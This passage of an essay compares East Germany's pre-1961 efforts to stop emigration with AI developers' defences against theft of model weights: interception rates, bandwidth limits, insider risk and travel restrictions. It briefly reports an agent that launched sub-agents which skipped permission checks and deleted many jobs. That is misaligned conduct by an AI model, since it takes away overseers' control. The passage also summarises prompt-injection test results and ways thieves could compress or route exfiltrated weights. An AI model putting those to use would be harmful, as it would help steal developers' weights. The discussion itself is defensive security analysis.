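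Suppose a developer holds its weights at ten sites, attackers try each site equally often, and each site has a 1 per cent chance of losing the weights in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is then about 9.6 per cent. The developer makes nine of the sites impossible to rob. If the attackers who would have tried those nine give up, the overall risk falls to 1 per cent. If they all turn to the tenth site, it faces ten times as many attempts, and the risk returns to about 9.6 per cent. If a third of them are displaced to the tenth site, roughly the highest estimate for East Germany in 1958, the risk is about 3.9 per cent.

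The share of blocked attempts that move elsewhere could be lower for weights than it was in Berlin. Every East German knew that the sector border was open, but an attacker has to find out which site is weakest, and a password stolen for one site may be useless at another. The share could also be higher, because a professional group can try many sites from the same desk without giving up a home or a job, as emigrants had to. I know of no data that settles this, so a developer should not assume that the attackers it keeps out of one site have stopped trying.

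### Developers and their suppliers

When a developer runs its model in another company's cloud, the cloud company usually secures the buildings, the machines and the software that keeps customers apart, while the developer secures its own accounts, settings and programs. Both can do their part well and still leave a security gap. For example, a cloud engineer repairing a faulty machine may be able to access its memory, but the developer cannot vet that engineer or watch the repair. The developer has the same problem East Germany had in Berlin, because it would suffer most from a theft but cannot order the change that would prevent it.

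West Germany welcomed most of the people who left East Germany and put them to work, but a cloud company wants to keep a developer's model weights from getting out. It would lose customers if thieves took the weights from its machines, and a contract can make it pay for its mistakes. A developer can also demand inspections or move its model to another supplier, whereas East Germany could not replace the Western powers as occupiers of West Berlin. Divided authority is therefore a problem for model weights too, but a smaller one. A supplier is more likely to leave a gap because it and the developer each think the other is covering it, or because closing it costs money, than because it wants the gap open.

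Business software is harder to manage this way because a large company buys so much of it. Payroll, messaging and customer records may each run on a different supplier's program, and a developer can hardly inspect them all. A flaw in one could let an outsider into the developer's office systems.

An intruder in the office systems would not necessarily reach the weights, which a developer can keep on separate machines behind a further barrier. But internal messages could still help a later thief, since they may reveal who has access to the weights and which systems are causing trouble. A developer that guards only the machines holding the weights would miss an intruder gathering this information.

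### Choosing how many places hold the weights

The strongest reason to doubt the comparison is that a developer chooses where its weights go. East Germany could not move West Berlin, and its own capital and rail lines were already in the city. A developer can turn down a partner cloud, delete old copies left over from training, or serve a model from three data centres instead of thirty. Each copy it avoids or deletes leaves one fewer to guard, and one fewer for attackers to turn to when the others are better protected.

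This is a real advantage, but using it costs money. Chips are scarce, so a developer may have to serve its model wherever it can rent them. Many customers prefer to buy through a cloud they already use, and some want their data to stay in their own country, which raises foreign legal problems. A company that keeps only one copy could also lose it in a fire. East Germany had some choice too. It could have sent trains around Berlin but decided against the disruption. A developer that needs the income from another site may well make a similar choice.

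The decision is easiest before a model goes on sale. An unreleased model has no customers, so it does not need serving sites or partner clouds, and the developer can keep it in one or two well-guarded places. The developer can then add sites one at a time, each only once it is as secure as those already in use. After the launch, closing a weak site means cutting off its users, much as closing the sector border cut off 52,000 East Berliners from their jobs.

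## The police cordon of 1960–61, and why one copy matters more than one emigrant

East Germany still did not have Moscow's consent to close the sector border when, in May 1960, its police began trying to catch people on their way to Berlin. They stopped roughly one in seven. This was a poor result for a great deal of police work, but each person they stopped stayed in East Germany, at least for a time. The same rate would give a company guarding model weights almost no protection, because a thief has to succeed only once.

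### Policing the roads and trains to Berlin

East Berlin was the capital, so the police could not simply turn travellers away. In 1960 they could stop Berlin-bound vehicles only "under the pretext of technical checks", according to a police paper that Major quotes. On the trains, the transport police posted escort squads with lists of wanted people. The squads also watched for farmers, young people and families, and held suspects in special compartments.

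Passengers who were leaving for good looked much like passengers visiting the capital, so the authorities also searched for signs of preparation. They enlisted mayors, employers, banks and post offices. They confiscated tens of thousands of parcels, presumably because people were posting their belongings ahead. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, recruited informers at taxi ranks and railway ticket offices. The authorities automatically investigated anyone who sold a car or other property. Stasi officers also interviewed people they suspected of planning to leave, hoping to frighten them into staying.

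These checks worked best against people who wanted to take something with them. People willing to leave their car and savings behind gave the police little reason to suspect them, and needed only a plausible explanation for the train journey.

Between May 1960 and the building of the Wall, the authorities detained more than 50,000 people on suspicion of trying to leave. Major reports that for each person they detained, six others got past them. The interception rate, the share of attempts that the guards stop, was therefore about one in seven, or 14 per cent.

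The West German figures are roughly consistent with this. West Germany recorded 207,026 arrivals in 1961. German History in Documents and Images' *Statistics on East German Resettlers, Refugees, and Escapees (1961–1990)* puts 52,324 of these after the Wall went up, which leaves about 155,000 before it. If the 199,188 departures of 1960 were spread evenly over the year, about 133,000 fell between May and December. The total is about 288,000 people, or just under six for each person detained.

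The cordon probably kept fewer people in the country than it stopped. Some of the 50,000 people counted as intercepted must have been ordinary travellers. Others could try again after the police let them go. If everyone they stopped tried again and faced the same odds, the police would stop both attempts for only one in 49 of the people who set out.

In its report on the last three months of 1960, the Stasi similarly concluded that "a comprehensive sealing-off of West Berlin is not possible" and that the security services could not deal with *Republikflucht* by themselves.

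### What one success costs

East Germany lost people one at a time. When a doctor left, a hospital had one fewer doctor, and the next doctor's departure was a loss of about the same size. If *n* people try to leave and the guards stop a share *q* of them, the state loses *n*(1 − *q*) people. Any increase in *q* reduces the loss proportionally, so even a cordon that stops only a few people is useful to the state.

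People got through the fortified border in every year it existed, but after 1961 the losses fell to a level East Germany could absorb. German History in Documents and Images records 5,761 people getting through in 1962, 1,135 in 1968 and 160 in 1985. The yearly figures from 1962 to 1988 add up to about 31,600, or some 1,200 a year from a country of about seventeen million. In 1960, East Germany had lost about 1,200 people every two or three days.

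A developer could not take the same view of 160 stolen copies of its weights, or even of one. Anyone with a complete copy can make more at almost no cost and pass them to others, who can do the same. By 2024, RAND knew of one leading model, and possibly a second, whose weights had leaked "irreversibly". The news reports it cites concern a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Many emigrants went back to East Germany, but returning a stolen file does not undo the theft, because the thief can keep a duplicate and the developer has no way to check.

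Some thefts are still worse than others. An intelligence service that steals a model may guard its copy as closely as the developer did, to keep its advantage. In that case, it still matters whether a criminal group later steals another copy. But the developer can't choose who steals the first copy or what they do with it, so it has to plan as though any complete copy could spread everywhere.

### The chance of at least one theft

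For weights, then, the number to watch is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. Suppose the guards stop each attempt with probability *q*, and the outcome of one attempt has no bearing on the next. They stop two in a row with probability *q* × *q*, and all *n* of them with probability *q*ⁿ. The chance of at least one theft is the remainder:

*P* = 1 − *q*ⁿ

If guards stopped one attempt in seven, as the cordon did, a single attempt to steal the weights would succeed 86 per cent of the time. With three attempts, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − (1/7)³, or 99.7 per cent. Even guards far better than the East German police would probably let at least one theft through if enough people tried.

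| Share of attempts stopped | Risk over 1 attempt | Risk over 10 attempts | Risk over 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.3% (one in seven) | 85.7% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 65% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

A developer that stops 99 per cent of attempts is more likely than not to lose its weights within 100 attempts. To keep that risk under 1 per cent, *q*¹⁰⁰ has to be at least 0.99, which requires an interception rate of about 99.99 per cent. The developer could then let through only one attempt in 10,000, rather than one in 100.

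The values of *n* and *q* depend on what counts as an attempt. RAND mentions a $400-a-month criminal service that sends tens of thousands of emails to trick people into giving up their passwords. If each email counts, *n* is enormous, but *q* is also very close to 1, because almost all the emails are deleted and few of the rest lead anywhere near the weights. If only intruders who have reached the servers count, both numbers are much lower. Either definition works if *n* and *q* both use it. A company's record of blocking 99.99 per cent of hostile emails is little evidence of how well it would stop the few people who get inside.

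Nobody has published an interception rate for weight theft, and general security ratings are only a rough guide to it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) cites a Financial Times report on security reviews that placed both companies at or just below level three on a five-level scale. Those ratings make a 99.99 per cent interception rate against a capable state seem unlikely.

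### Where the formula misleads

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but they rarely are. Attackers face the same defences, so whatever stops one tends to stop others who try the same thing.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a developer's defences have a 1 per cent chance of containing a flaw that every attacker can exploit, and otherwise stop everybody. Any single attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, as in the table, but either all attempts succeed or none does. The risk of at least one success in 100 attempts is therefore also 1 per cent, not the 63 per cent given by the formula.

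Real attacks seem to fall in between. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Against one type of agent without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, they would have reached that rate by about the eighth. Stealing weights differs from hijacking an agent, but persistence is likely to follow a similar pattern there, helping an attacker a good deal, though less than the formula predicts.

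Learning from failed attempts can raise or lower the odds that later ones succeed. An attacker who fails may find out where the alarm is and avoid it next time. A developer can repair the flaw that let an intruder in, but only if it notices the attempt, so an attack that fails unnoticed helps the attacker more than the developer.

Independence also matters between the barriers a single attacker has to cross, and there it helps the developer. Two independent barriers that each stop 99 per cent of attempts together let through one in 10,000, which achieves the 99.99 per cent that seemed so hard to reach with a single barrier. But if one administrator's account opens both, the second adds nothing against a thief who has stolen it. Experts told RAND that even well-layered systems may give a few people emergency access that bypasses most of the layers, for instance by letting them use every encryption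 key. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires links between sites to have at least two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers so that they are less likely to share a flaw.

### Reducing the number of attempts

A developer can also lower the risk by reducing the number of attempts. With an interception rate of 99 per cent, cutting attempts from 100 to ten lowers the risk from 63 to 9.6 per cent, almost as much as raising the interception rate to 99.9 per cent would.

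The Stasi's interviews and the threat of three years in prison were meant to work this way. Nobody knows how many people they deterred, because people who decided to stay home don't appear in either side's figures. The interception rate doesn't measure this effect, so a low rate could mean that a cordon is useless or that it frightens off all but the most determined. Almost 200,000 people left East Germany in 1960, so its cordon was clearly not frightening enough to stop all but the most determined.

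Deterrence should work quite well on an employee with a career and a home in the developer's own country. It should work much less well on a criminal group that operates from abroad and can try again the next day, and less still on an intelligence service, whose staff are employed to make such attempts. A foreign hacker who fails usually loses only some time, far less than the job, child's university place or years of freedom that an East German could lose after a failed escape.

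Other protections may even increase the number of theft attempts. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security researcher's summary on ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic expects weight theft to become harder to stop, partly because stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive as the company checks its customers more strictly and makes distillation harder.

### A file that takes months to move

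We have assumed so far that guards get one chance to stop each attempt. That was roughly true in Berlin, where crossing took a few minutes. But a hardware limit on outbound bandwidth can make stealing model weights take months, which could give guards more than one chance to stop the theft.

A 2-terabyte model is 16 trillion bits. Copying it out over a connection that carries a billion bits a second takes about four and a half hours. If hardware limits the connection to a million bits a second, the same transfer takes 16 million seconds, or about 185 days.

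The multiplication that worked against the guards now helps them, because a thief has to go unnoticed on every one of those days. If weak monitoring has only a 2 per cent chance of spotting the theft on any given day, the thief's chance of going unnoticed for all 185 days is 0.98¹⁸⁵, or about 2.4 per cent. At the higher speed the theft takes an afternoon, and the same monitoring would almost certainly miss it. A thief whom the guards interrupt halfway also gains much less than half the value, because the layers of a model depend on one another and part of the file will not run as a complete model.

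This calculation also has a problem with independence, because monitoring that does not cover a machine on the first day will probably not cover it on the hundredth. ai.rud.is describes a case at Anthropic in which an employee whose AI use was not logged set an agent to work on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started others that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. Copying weights deletes nothing, so a slow theft through an unmonitored channel could finish without anyone noticing.

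A tight enough limit on outgoing data works even if nobody notices the theft. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the output of language models, points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, no attacker can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* relies on this. It calls for a hardware limit low enough, relative to the model's size, that theft would take too long to be worthwhile, and treats monitoring as an addition. At a tenth of the rate in the example, the transfer would take five years, and the stolen model would be long out of date.

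### How tight the limit can be

But customers' answers leave through the same connection. A million bits a second is enough for about 600 answers at once, if each runs at 50 tokens a second and a token is four bytes. A service that writes 100,000 answers at once needs 160 times as much. A thief who used all of that capacity would have the 2 terabytes in 28 hours, but customers would notice that their answers had stopped. A thief who used only 1 per cent would need about 116 days and might well escape notice.

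A limit therefore protects a model best when few people use the model. A developer can set a very low limit for a model it keeps for its own research, but a model that serves the public needs a higher limit and better monitoring.

Compression can ease this conflict. Ordinary text compresses well and weights are generally harder to compress, so a developer that compresses its answers can lower the limit on outgoing data without slowing users down. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests going further by having the most capable models only answer short questions from a weaker model, which would write the full text for the user. Hardly any data would then have to leave the machines holding the most valuable weights.

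Thieves can also compress the weights before sending them. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns that this makes theft faster, but still counts strict upload limits among the simplest and most effective defences. If a thief could reduce the file to a quarter of its size, the 185 days would become 46. A developer that sets its limit by the size of the original file will overestimate how long a theft would take.

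The limit can also depend on the purpose of the traffic. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes that no message should leave the server unless it matches an incoming request. A program planted inside could then send data out only if an accomplice outside kept requesting it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise recommends that programs reach a model only through a narrow interface, with measures there to detect or prevent exfiltration.

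### What Anthropic has said about its limits

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced "preliminary" bandwidth limits on data leaving the systems that hold its model weights, and called them more experimental than its other measures. The company expected the limits to become low enough over time that even a thief who had broken into much of the rest of its systems would find it very difficult to take the weights before someone noticed. It also reported that setting any limit required its engineers to find out what data was leaving and why, which made unusual traffic easier to spot.

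In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed bandwidth limits first among ten notable controls and claimed only that they make theft slower and easier to detect. According to ai.rud.is, the limits were still on the list in August, but Anthropic had blacked out caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, so outsiders cannot tell whether the bandwidth limits have a known weakness.

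Anthropic does not claim that these controls would stop everyone. The February report excludes attacks by capable states and by insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. Those insiders are also the most likely to know a way around the limit.

The most obvious way around a bandwidth limit is through an exception to it. In 2025 Anthropic was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its security controls in general. Developers need some exceptions to bandwidth limits to run their business. After training a model, a developer must send terabytes of weights to every data centre that will serve it, and a limit that would delay a thief by six months would delay the launch by just as long. If the developer opens a fast channel for these transfers, a thief who gains control of it can use it too.

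The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* deals with this by keeping the network limit and requiring larger transfers to travel on encrypted disks. The standard acknowledges that this could rule out training one model across several distant sites, which must constantly exchange large amounts of data. The disk requirement also means someone regularly carries a complete copy of the weights out of the building. That copy's security depends on the encryption and the people who hold the keys, because the bandwidth limit has no effect on physical transfers.

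## How new restrictions hasten departures

Restricting people's movement can give them a new reason to leave, an effect that restricting outgoing data does not have on files. Some East Germans resented each new control, and others took it as a warning that they might soon lose the chance to go. It is hard to say how many left for either reason, because the forced collectivization of farms, food shortages and the consistently more comfortable life in West Germany also gave people reasons to leave.

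### Controls as a grievance

In 1952, the year it closed the inner German border, East Germany also severely cut visas for visits to the West. Major traces part of the uprising of June 1953 to the discontent this caused. Departures rose from 165,648 in 1951 to 182,393 in 1952 and 331,390 in 1953, according to figures reproduced by bpb. But the visa cuts came with a wider programme, the "construction of socialism", which also put pressure on independent farmers, craftspeople and the churches.

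The summer of 1953 is a better test, because the government briefly changed direction. Under pressure from Moscow, it announced a "New Course" in June that relaxed much of this programme, and it began approving almost all private trips to the West. Although leaving had become easier, arrivals in West Germany fell from 40,381 in June to 17,260 in July and 14,682 in August, according to van Melis and Bispinck.

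People seem to have stayed mostly because the state had stopped threatening their livelihoods, and the travel rules were probably not the main reason. Between 1953 and 1954 the number of farmers who left fell from 11,613 to 2,389, and the number of craftspeople roughly halved, but the number of workers who left rose from 48,431 to 52,145. Workers could travel more freely too, but the New Course had not withdrawn the higher output quotas that the government had imposed on them in May. The effect did not last, and by 1955 total departures were back up to 252,870.

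The authorities also punished the relatives of people who had left, by refusing their children university places or moving them to the bottom of the housing queue. Major thinks this made friends and relations more likely to follow. The police had seen that refusing permission to leave could have the same effect. In May 1954 a senior officer asked whether wives could join husbands who had fled, and the passport department replied that the wives would probably flee if refused.

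Many people would have followed their relatives even without penalties. Those who had already gone could describe the route, recommend an employer and offer a bed. So many textile workers from Forst followed a former factory owner to Iserlohn, in West Germany, that people called the place "Little Forst". Almost all the teachers who fled in August 1960 had relatives or friends in the West, many of whom had fled earlier. Nobody can now tell who left because of a penalty and who left because they had somewhere to go.

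### Who left, and what they wanted

*Occupational Breakdown of Refugee Movement in Percentages (1952–1961)*, from German History in Documents and Images, gives each group's share of all departures. These are some of the groups:

| Share of departures (%) | 1952–57 | 1958 | 1959 | 1960 | Jan–June 1961 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry and manufacturing | 20.7 | 19.3 | 20.1 | 21.3 | 22.3 |
| Trade and commerce | 11.8 | 11.8 | 12.0 | 11.8 | 12.0 |
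| Farming | 7.6 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 7.4 | 6.1 |
| Technical fields | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Intellectual and artistic fields | 1.5 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| University students | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Children and school pupils | 21.0 | 20.2 | 17.7 | 20.4 | 19.5 |
| Pensioners | 4.4 | 6.8 | 10.3 | 7.6 | 8.4 |

About half of those who left were under 25. Industrial workers were the largest occupational group, but East Germany could not easily replace the few professionals who left. The 150,000 people who left between January and early August 1961 included over 500 doctors and more than 1,000 teachers, according to Time's August 1961 article *Torschlusspanik*.

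Some of the changes in the table match changes in policy. The share of students tripled in 1958, when the government was tightening political control of the universities. In spring 1960 the government forced most of the remaining independent farmers into collectives, and the share of farmers rose by half that year. Based on these shares and the yearly totals, about 7,200 farmers left for the West in 1959 and about 14,700 in 1960. This rise of about 7,500 accounts for only about one-seventh of the increase in departures in 1960. Counting farmers' families, whom the table lists separately, would raise that fraction, as would counting people who left because collectivisation made the food shortages worse.

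Most people left for economic reasons, and East German officials knew it. In July 1958 the government announced that East Germany would overtake West Germany in consumption within three years. The plan depended partly on a West German slump that did not come, and East German statisticians were using West German figures from 1956–57 for comparison. The government also ended rationing in 1958, which set off a rush on scarce goods. Bakeries sometimes closed at midday, and butchers ran out of sausages before they had served everyone in the queue. In April 1961, Yuri Gagarin's orbit of the earth prompted jokes among shoppers about East Germany's shortage of milk.

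The plan did not fail immediately. Departures in 1959 were the lowest for any full year since West Germany began counting, partly because of the 1957 passport law. But the government had made a promise that anyone with a relative in the West could check, and it then made the shortages worse. By early 1961, car factories were working half days for lack of materials. Well-trained workers played cards until supplies arrived, and took home less pay.

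Other people left because of how the state treated them at work. A children's doctor who left in October 1960 wrote that he did not want to waste his working life, and asked the district medical officer to give his furniture to his clinic, which was short of it. A philosophy student wrote that she could not learn in an atmosphere of distrust. Academics had complained for years that bans on attending conferences in the West unreasonably restricted their work, and the New Course relaxed those bans for a time. Van Melis and Bispinck conclude that the state's excessive suspicion drove many people out.

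### The rush of summer 1961

On 15 June 1961 Walter Ulbricht, the East German leader, declared that "Nobody intends to put up a wall!" (German History in Documents and Images, *Walter Ulbricht's Speech on the Berlin Question*). Major argues that this denial only accelerated the rush to leave. Germans called the mood *Torschlusspanik*, the fear that a gate is about to close.

In March, 16,094 people left, about 520 a day. *Berlin before the Wall* reports that 30,415 applied for emergency accommodation in July, about 980 a day. According to the daily entries in Chronik der Mauer's *Chronicle 1961*, the Marienfelde camp alone registered about 1,860 people a day over the last five days before the border closed, and about 2,400 on the last day.

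The surge may have had causes other than Ulbricht's words. Roos, writing for History.com, dates it to the failure of the Vienna summit between Kennedy and Khrushchev earlier that June. The food supply was poor, and the summer holidays gave families a plausible reason to travel. On 2 August the police began taking identity cards from people who lived in the East and worked in West Berlin, and briefly arresting some of them.

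Fear of closure explains the timing better than wages or food, which changed little in the last week. Time reported that everything the leaders did to stop the flow seemed to increase it, and that minor party officials were boasting that all the exits would soon be sealed. Police analysts had noticed in earlier years that departures rose whenever the status of West Berlin was in the news.

Refugees' own accounts don't settle whether new restrictions hastened their departures. In July a 24-year-old machine fitter told staff at Marienfelde that he had insulted Soviet soldiers and that a party member had then threatened him. A tractor driver mentioned pressure to join the party, poor pay, poor food and his children's Christian upbringing. Both men explained why they wanted to leave, but not why they left that month.

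The government closed the border on 13 August, and most of those who had waited could no longer leave. If the border had stayed open, the rush might have mattered little, because many of those who hurried would have left later anyway. Instead, the government lost some people it would otherwise have kept, because it let them see what was coming.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman proposed in 1970 that unhappy people can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. He thought of these mainly as alternatives, because where leaving is easy, the people most likely to protest tend to go instead. That fits East Germany in the 1950s fairly well, since the state lost workers through the open border but was also rid of many critics.

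Hirschman's earlier theory, which treats exit (leaving) and voice (protest) mainly as rivals, fits 1989 less well. In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, Hirschman (1993) examined how departures and mass demonstrations combined that year to bring down the regime. Some demonstrators in Leipzig demanded to leave, while others shouted that they were staying, which some of them meant as a threat that the regime wouldn't get rid of them. The main criticism of the theory came from Detlef Pollack, a Leipzig sociologist who had watched the events closely and argued that exit and voice had reinforced each other. Hirschman called Pollack's articles the most stimulating response to his work, and his own essay describes a more complicated relationship than his earlier theory did.

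Exit and voice could also support each other before the Wall. *Before the Wall* (Ross 2002) uses East German archives to show that people who stayed could bargain with officials because they might leave. The state gave doctors and engineers special treatment to keep them, which other workers resented. Hirschman's account of 1953 also contains a factual mistake. He linked that year's high departures to the failure of the uprising, but van Melis and Bispinck point out that the monthly figures fell sharply right after it.

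Ross's finding is probably the most useful part of this debate for a company that guards model weights. A researcher whom rivals would gladly hire can object to a security rule and expect managers to listen, and can resign if the rule stays. Losing an unhappy researcher is safer than keeping one who can still reach the weights, provided the company cancels the researcher's access on the last day. Rules that make resignation harder could therefore make theft more likely.

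### Buying before the ban

The evidence of a rush is better for the trade in AI chips than for the theft of weights. The United States restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia, the leading manufacturer, then designed versions with slower connections between chips, which it could still sell there. Chinese internet companies ordered large numbers of these in 2023, when many people expected tighter rules. That October, the United States restricted these versions too. In November, Tencent, one of the buyers, told investors it had enough chips in stock to develop its AI model for at least a couple more generations.

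As in Berlin, people who expected a route to close used it while it was open, and kept what they had gained after it closed. But companies around the world were ordering as many AI chips as they could get in 2023, so Chinese companies would have bought many even without the threat of new rules. The size of their stock is therefore a poor measure of the rush to buy before the rules changed.

Chip buyers had a legal route that was about to close, whereas someone who copies weights without permission is already breaking the rules. A new security measure could still prompt people with legitimate access to rush to copy the weights. If a company announces that researchers will lose direct access at the end of the month, a researcher in the middle of an experiment has a reason to save a copy somewhere convenient. An insider who had vaguely considered selling the weights would have to take them before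 then.

The company can avoid most of this by changing permissions first and explaining afterwards. Permissions can be changed in minutes, without the barbed wire and troop movements that might have given away a border closure. The company can also let researchers finish urgent work through an interface. Governments find it harder to act without warning, since they often publish or debate a rule before it takes effect. If a proposed law would restrict models that anyone can download, people would have a strong reason to download them first.

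### When secrecy makes work worse

It is harder to say whether strict secrecy makes AI staff leave or leak, because the evidence is mostly anecdotal. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish, and quoted a former employee who called this a career killer. This makes it plausible that secrecy drives some researchers to leave, but it is not enough to estimate how many resign over secrecy, let alone how many leak because of it.

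The experts RAND consulted for its study of algorithmic know-how disagreed about whether strong security measures were worth the damage to productivity, collaboration and company culture. Both sides mostly accepted that security was needed and that the harm would be serious. Their views are informed opinion about disruption at work, and RAND did not try to count the resignations or leaks that might follow.

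East German academics' complaints about conference bans suggest that staff will most resent rules that keep them from building a reputation. Researchers do this by publishing and by meeting others in their field, and they take that reputation to their next job. A bandwidth limit may delay their work, but it harms their prospects much less because they can still go to conferences.

A researcher can also escape a company's rules far more easily than an East German could escape the state's. Researchers can move to another laboratory without stealing files or travelling in secret, so resentment will probably lead to many more resignations than thefts. The knowledge that departing staff take with them is a separate problem, since the danger to the weights comes mainly from people who still have access and are angry enough to do harm. RAND includes protected channels for whistleblowers among its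 measures for the second of its five levels. These could help because an employee who can report a concern safely has less reason to take documents to a journalist.

### From guarding files to restricting people

RAND's study of know-how uses a five-level scale modelled on the one for weights. Measures up to the third level mostly concern devices, documents and conduct at work. At the fourth, they extend to employees' private lives. Staff would need approval for foreign travel, especially to high-risk countries, and would have to disclose relationships that could expose them to pressure. The company would review their publications and set rules for their use of social media, and they could work remotely only from approved offices.

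At the fifth level, the company could forbid some trips and might require staff to live on or next to the site. RAND describes what such protection would take but does not recommend that every company adopt it. It also expects these measures to cause more friction than weight security does, since know-how is harder to contain than a file.

Some restrictions of this kind already exist in China, according to press reports. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. The Information reported that year that the AI company DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. Holding passports is more restrictive than advising against travel to one country, because people without passports cannot leave at all.

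These measures raise the same moral objection as East Germany's border. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, adopted in 1948, states that "Everyone has the right to leave any country, including his own". The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a later treaty, allows governments to restrict this right by law where national security requires it. But a government has to justify each restriction, and stopping people from leaving because they know something valuable is close to what East Germany did with its doctors.

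The objection to the Berlin Wall, that it confined people, applies only to the parts of a weight-security regime that restrict people, and it is stronger the harder those restrictions are to escape. Most of the regime restricts files, which have no right to leave, and encrypting a file or slowing its transfer confines nobody. An employee who accepts a travel rule and can end it by resigning has given up much less than one whose government keeps their passport after the job ends. A requirement to live on site falls somewhere between the two, depending on whether staff can realistically refuse.

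There is still a security argument for travel limits, even when the company only wants to protect its weights. A foreign intelligence service could recruit or threaten an engineer on a trip abroad and wait for the engineer to return to work. A company can reduce this danger without restricting travel by requiring two people to approve any access to the weights. The foreign service would then have to recruit or threaten both.

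## What it took to close the Berlin border, and what full protection of weights would take

The train checks, the passport law and the punishment of relatives were substitutes for closing the sector border, which Walter Ulbricht had wanted to do since at least early 1953. He needed Moscow's permission, which took him more than eight years to get.

### Why Moscow refused

Two weeks after Stalin died in March 1953, his successors rejected Ulbricht's plan as "politically unacceptable and grossly simplistic". Harrison (2004) writes in *Moscow Stonewalled Until 1961* that they expected it to turn Germans on both sides of the border against the East German and Soviet regimes. They also expected it to cause trouble with the United States, Britain and France that they thought they could and must avoid.

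Their alternative was the New Course of June 1953, which was supposed to give people less reason to leave. Ulbricht put as little of it into practice as he could because he feared that a milder regime would lose control of the country. Harrison (1998), in *Research in Former Soviet and East German Archives on the Cold War*, thinks he was probably right. She calls his method "the power of nonimplementation". Each time Moscow recommended gentler policies, Ulbricht did not carry them out, and people kept leaving.

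Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader for most of this period, thought closing the border would look like a defeat and might provoke the West. In November 1958 he instead tried to force a settlement by threatening to sign a separate peace treaty with East Germany, give it control of the routes to West Berlin and make West Berlin a "free city". The Western powers did not give way, and he did not carry out the threats.

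### What changed Khrushchev's mind

Ulbricht began acting on his own in September 1960. He announced that Western diplomats accredited to West Germany would need his foreign ministry's permission to enter East Berlin. Until then, they had only had to show their papers to Soviet guards. Nobody had told the Soviets, who were "astounded". In October an official at their embassy reported that the East Germans were studying how to end free movement across the sector border. Khrushchev had promised to change nothing in Berlin before he met the new American president, John F. Kennedy, so at a meeting on 30 November he told Ulbricht to wait.

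In January 1961 an East German delegation arrived unannounced in Moscow on its way to a month-long visit to China, which was by then the Soviet Union's rival for leadership of the communist world. The delegates assured the Soviets that they would discuss only economics in China, but they also discussed West Berlin with the Chinese foreign minister, who fully supported East German policy. Harrison interprets the trip as a shrewd way to pressure Moscow. A former East German diplomat who was serving in Beijing at the time told her that the East German leadership tended to use its relations with China this way.

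The Soviets were also learning that milder restrictions did not work. In April 1961 an official at their East Berlin embassy reported that the passport law and the checks on roads and railways had "not yielded the expected results". In May the ambassador, Mikhail Pervukhin, wrote that the East Germans wanted to shut "the door to the West" immediately. He complained that they were impatient, because closing the border then would have made it harder to negotiate a peace treaty.

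Kennedy met Khrushchev in Vienna in June and refused to back down on Berlin. In July Khrushchev agreed to close the border. Harrison attributes his decision to Kennedy's refusal, the growing number of refugees and Ulbricht's behaviour, including his approach to China. She argues that Khrushchev also wanted to confine Ulbricht, who could make much less trouble at a closed border than at an open one. In late September Khrushchev told Ulbricht to avoid any new measures that would change the border controls.

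Closing the border was still risky and embarrassing in July 1961. But leaving it open had become more damaging to the Soviet Union itself, and Khrushchev no longer had much hope of a negotiated solution. "We cannot and must not lose out to West Germany," his colleague Anastas Mikoyan told the East Germans after the summit. If East Germany collapsed, people everywhere would see it as a failure of Soviet communism.

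### How far East Berlin drove the decision

Harrison concludes that Ulbricht's government was central to the decision and that the Soviets "only reluctantly acquiesced". Earlier histories had treated the Wall mainly as a Soviet act. Egon Krenz, a later East German leader, also blamed the Soviets, along with the Cold War in general, when he was tried after reunification over the deaths at the Wall. Harrison's documents considerably weaken that defence.

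Madarász, reviewing Harrison's *Driving the Soviets up the Wall*, admires the research but thinks the phrase "the tail wagged the dog" slightly overstates the case. Ulbricht pressed hard but never openly opposed Soviet policy, which in her view would have been suicidal, and he did not dare to close the border without Soviet support. Madarász is also less inclined than Harrison to blame the exodus on Ulbricht's desire for power. She cites the economic historian André Steiner, who found that by the late 1950s Soviet and other Eastern Bloc deliveries were too small and too poor in quality to keep the East German economy going.

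Harrison's own evidence supports Madarász on the Soviet veto, since Moscow held Ulbricht back in November 1960 and again in May 1961. But the veto explains only why the border stayed open. Explaining why it closed when it did requires something like Harrison's account of the pressure on Khrushchev. On either view, East Germany could not stop the loss of its people on its own authority, and Moscow had reasons to wait.

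### The closure and its price

Minutes that Harrison found in the Stasi archive record an order to prepare the operation, codenamed "Rose", "with the preservation of conspiracy and under the strictest secrecy". Secrecy was essential because rumours alone had already brought thousands of people to the reception camps. The authorities chose Sunday 13 August, during the summer holidays. In the early hours, police and factory militias put up temporary barriers along the sector border and tore up the paving of the streets that crossed it.

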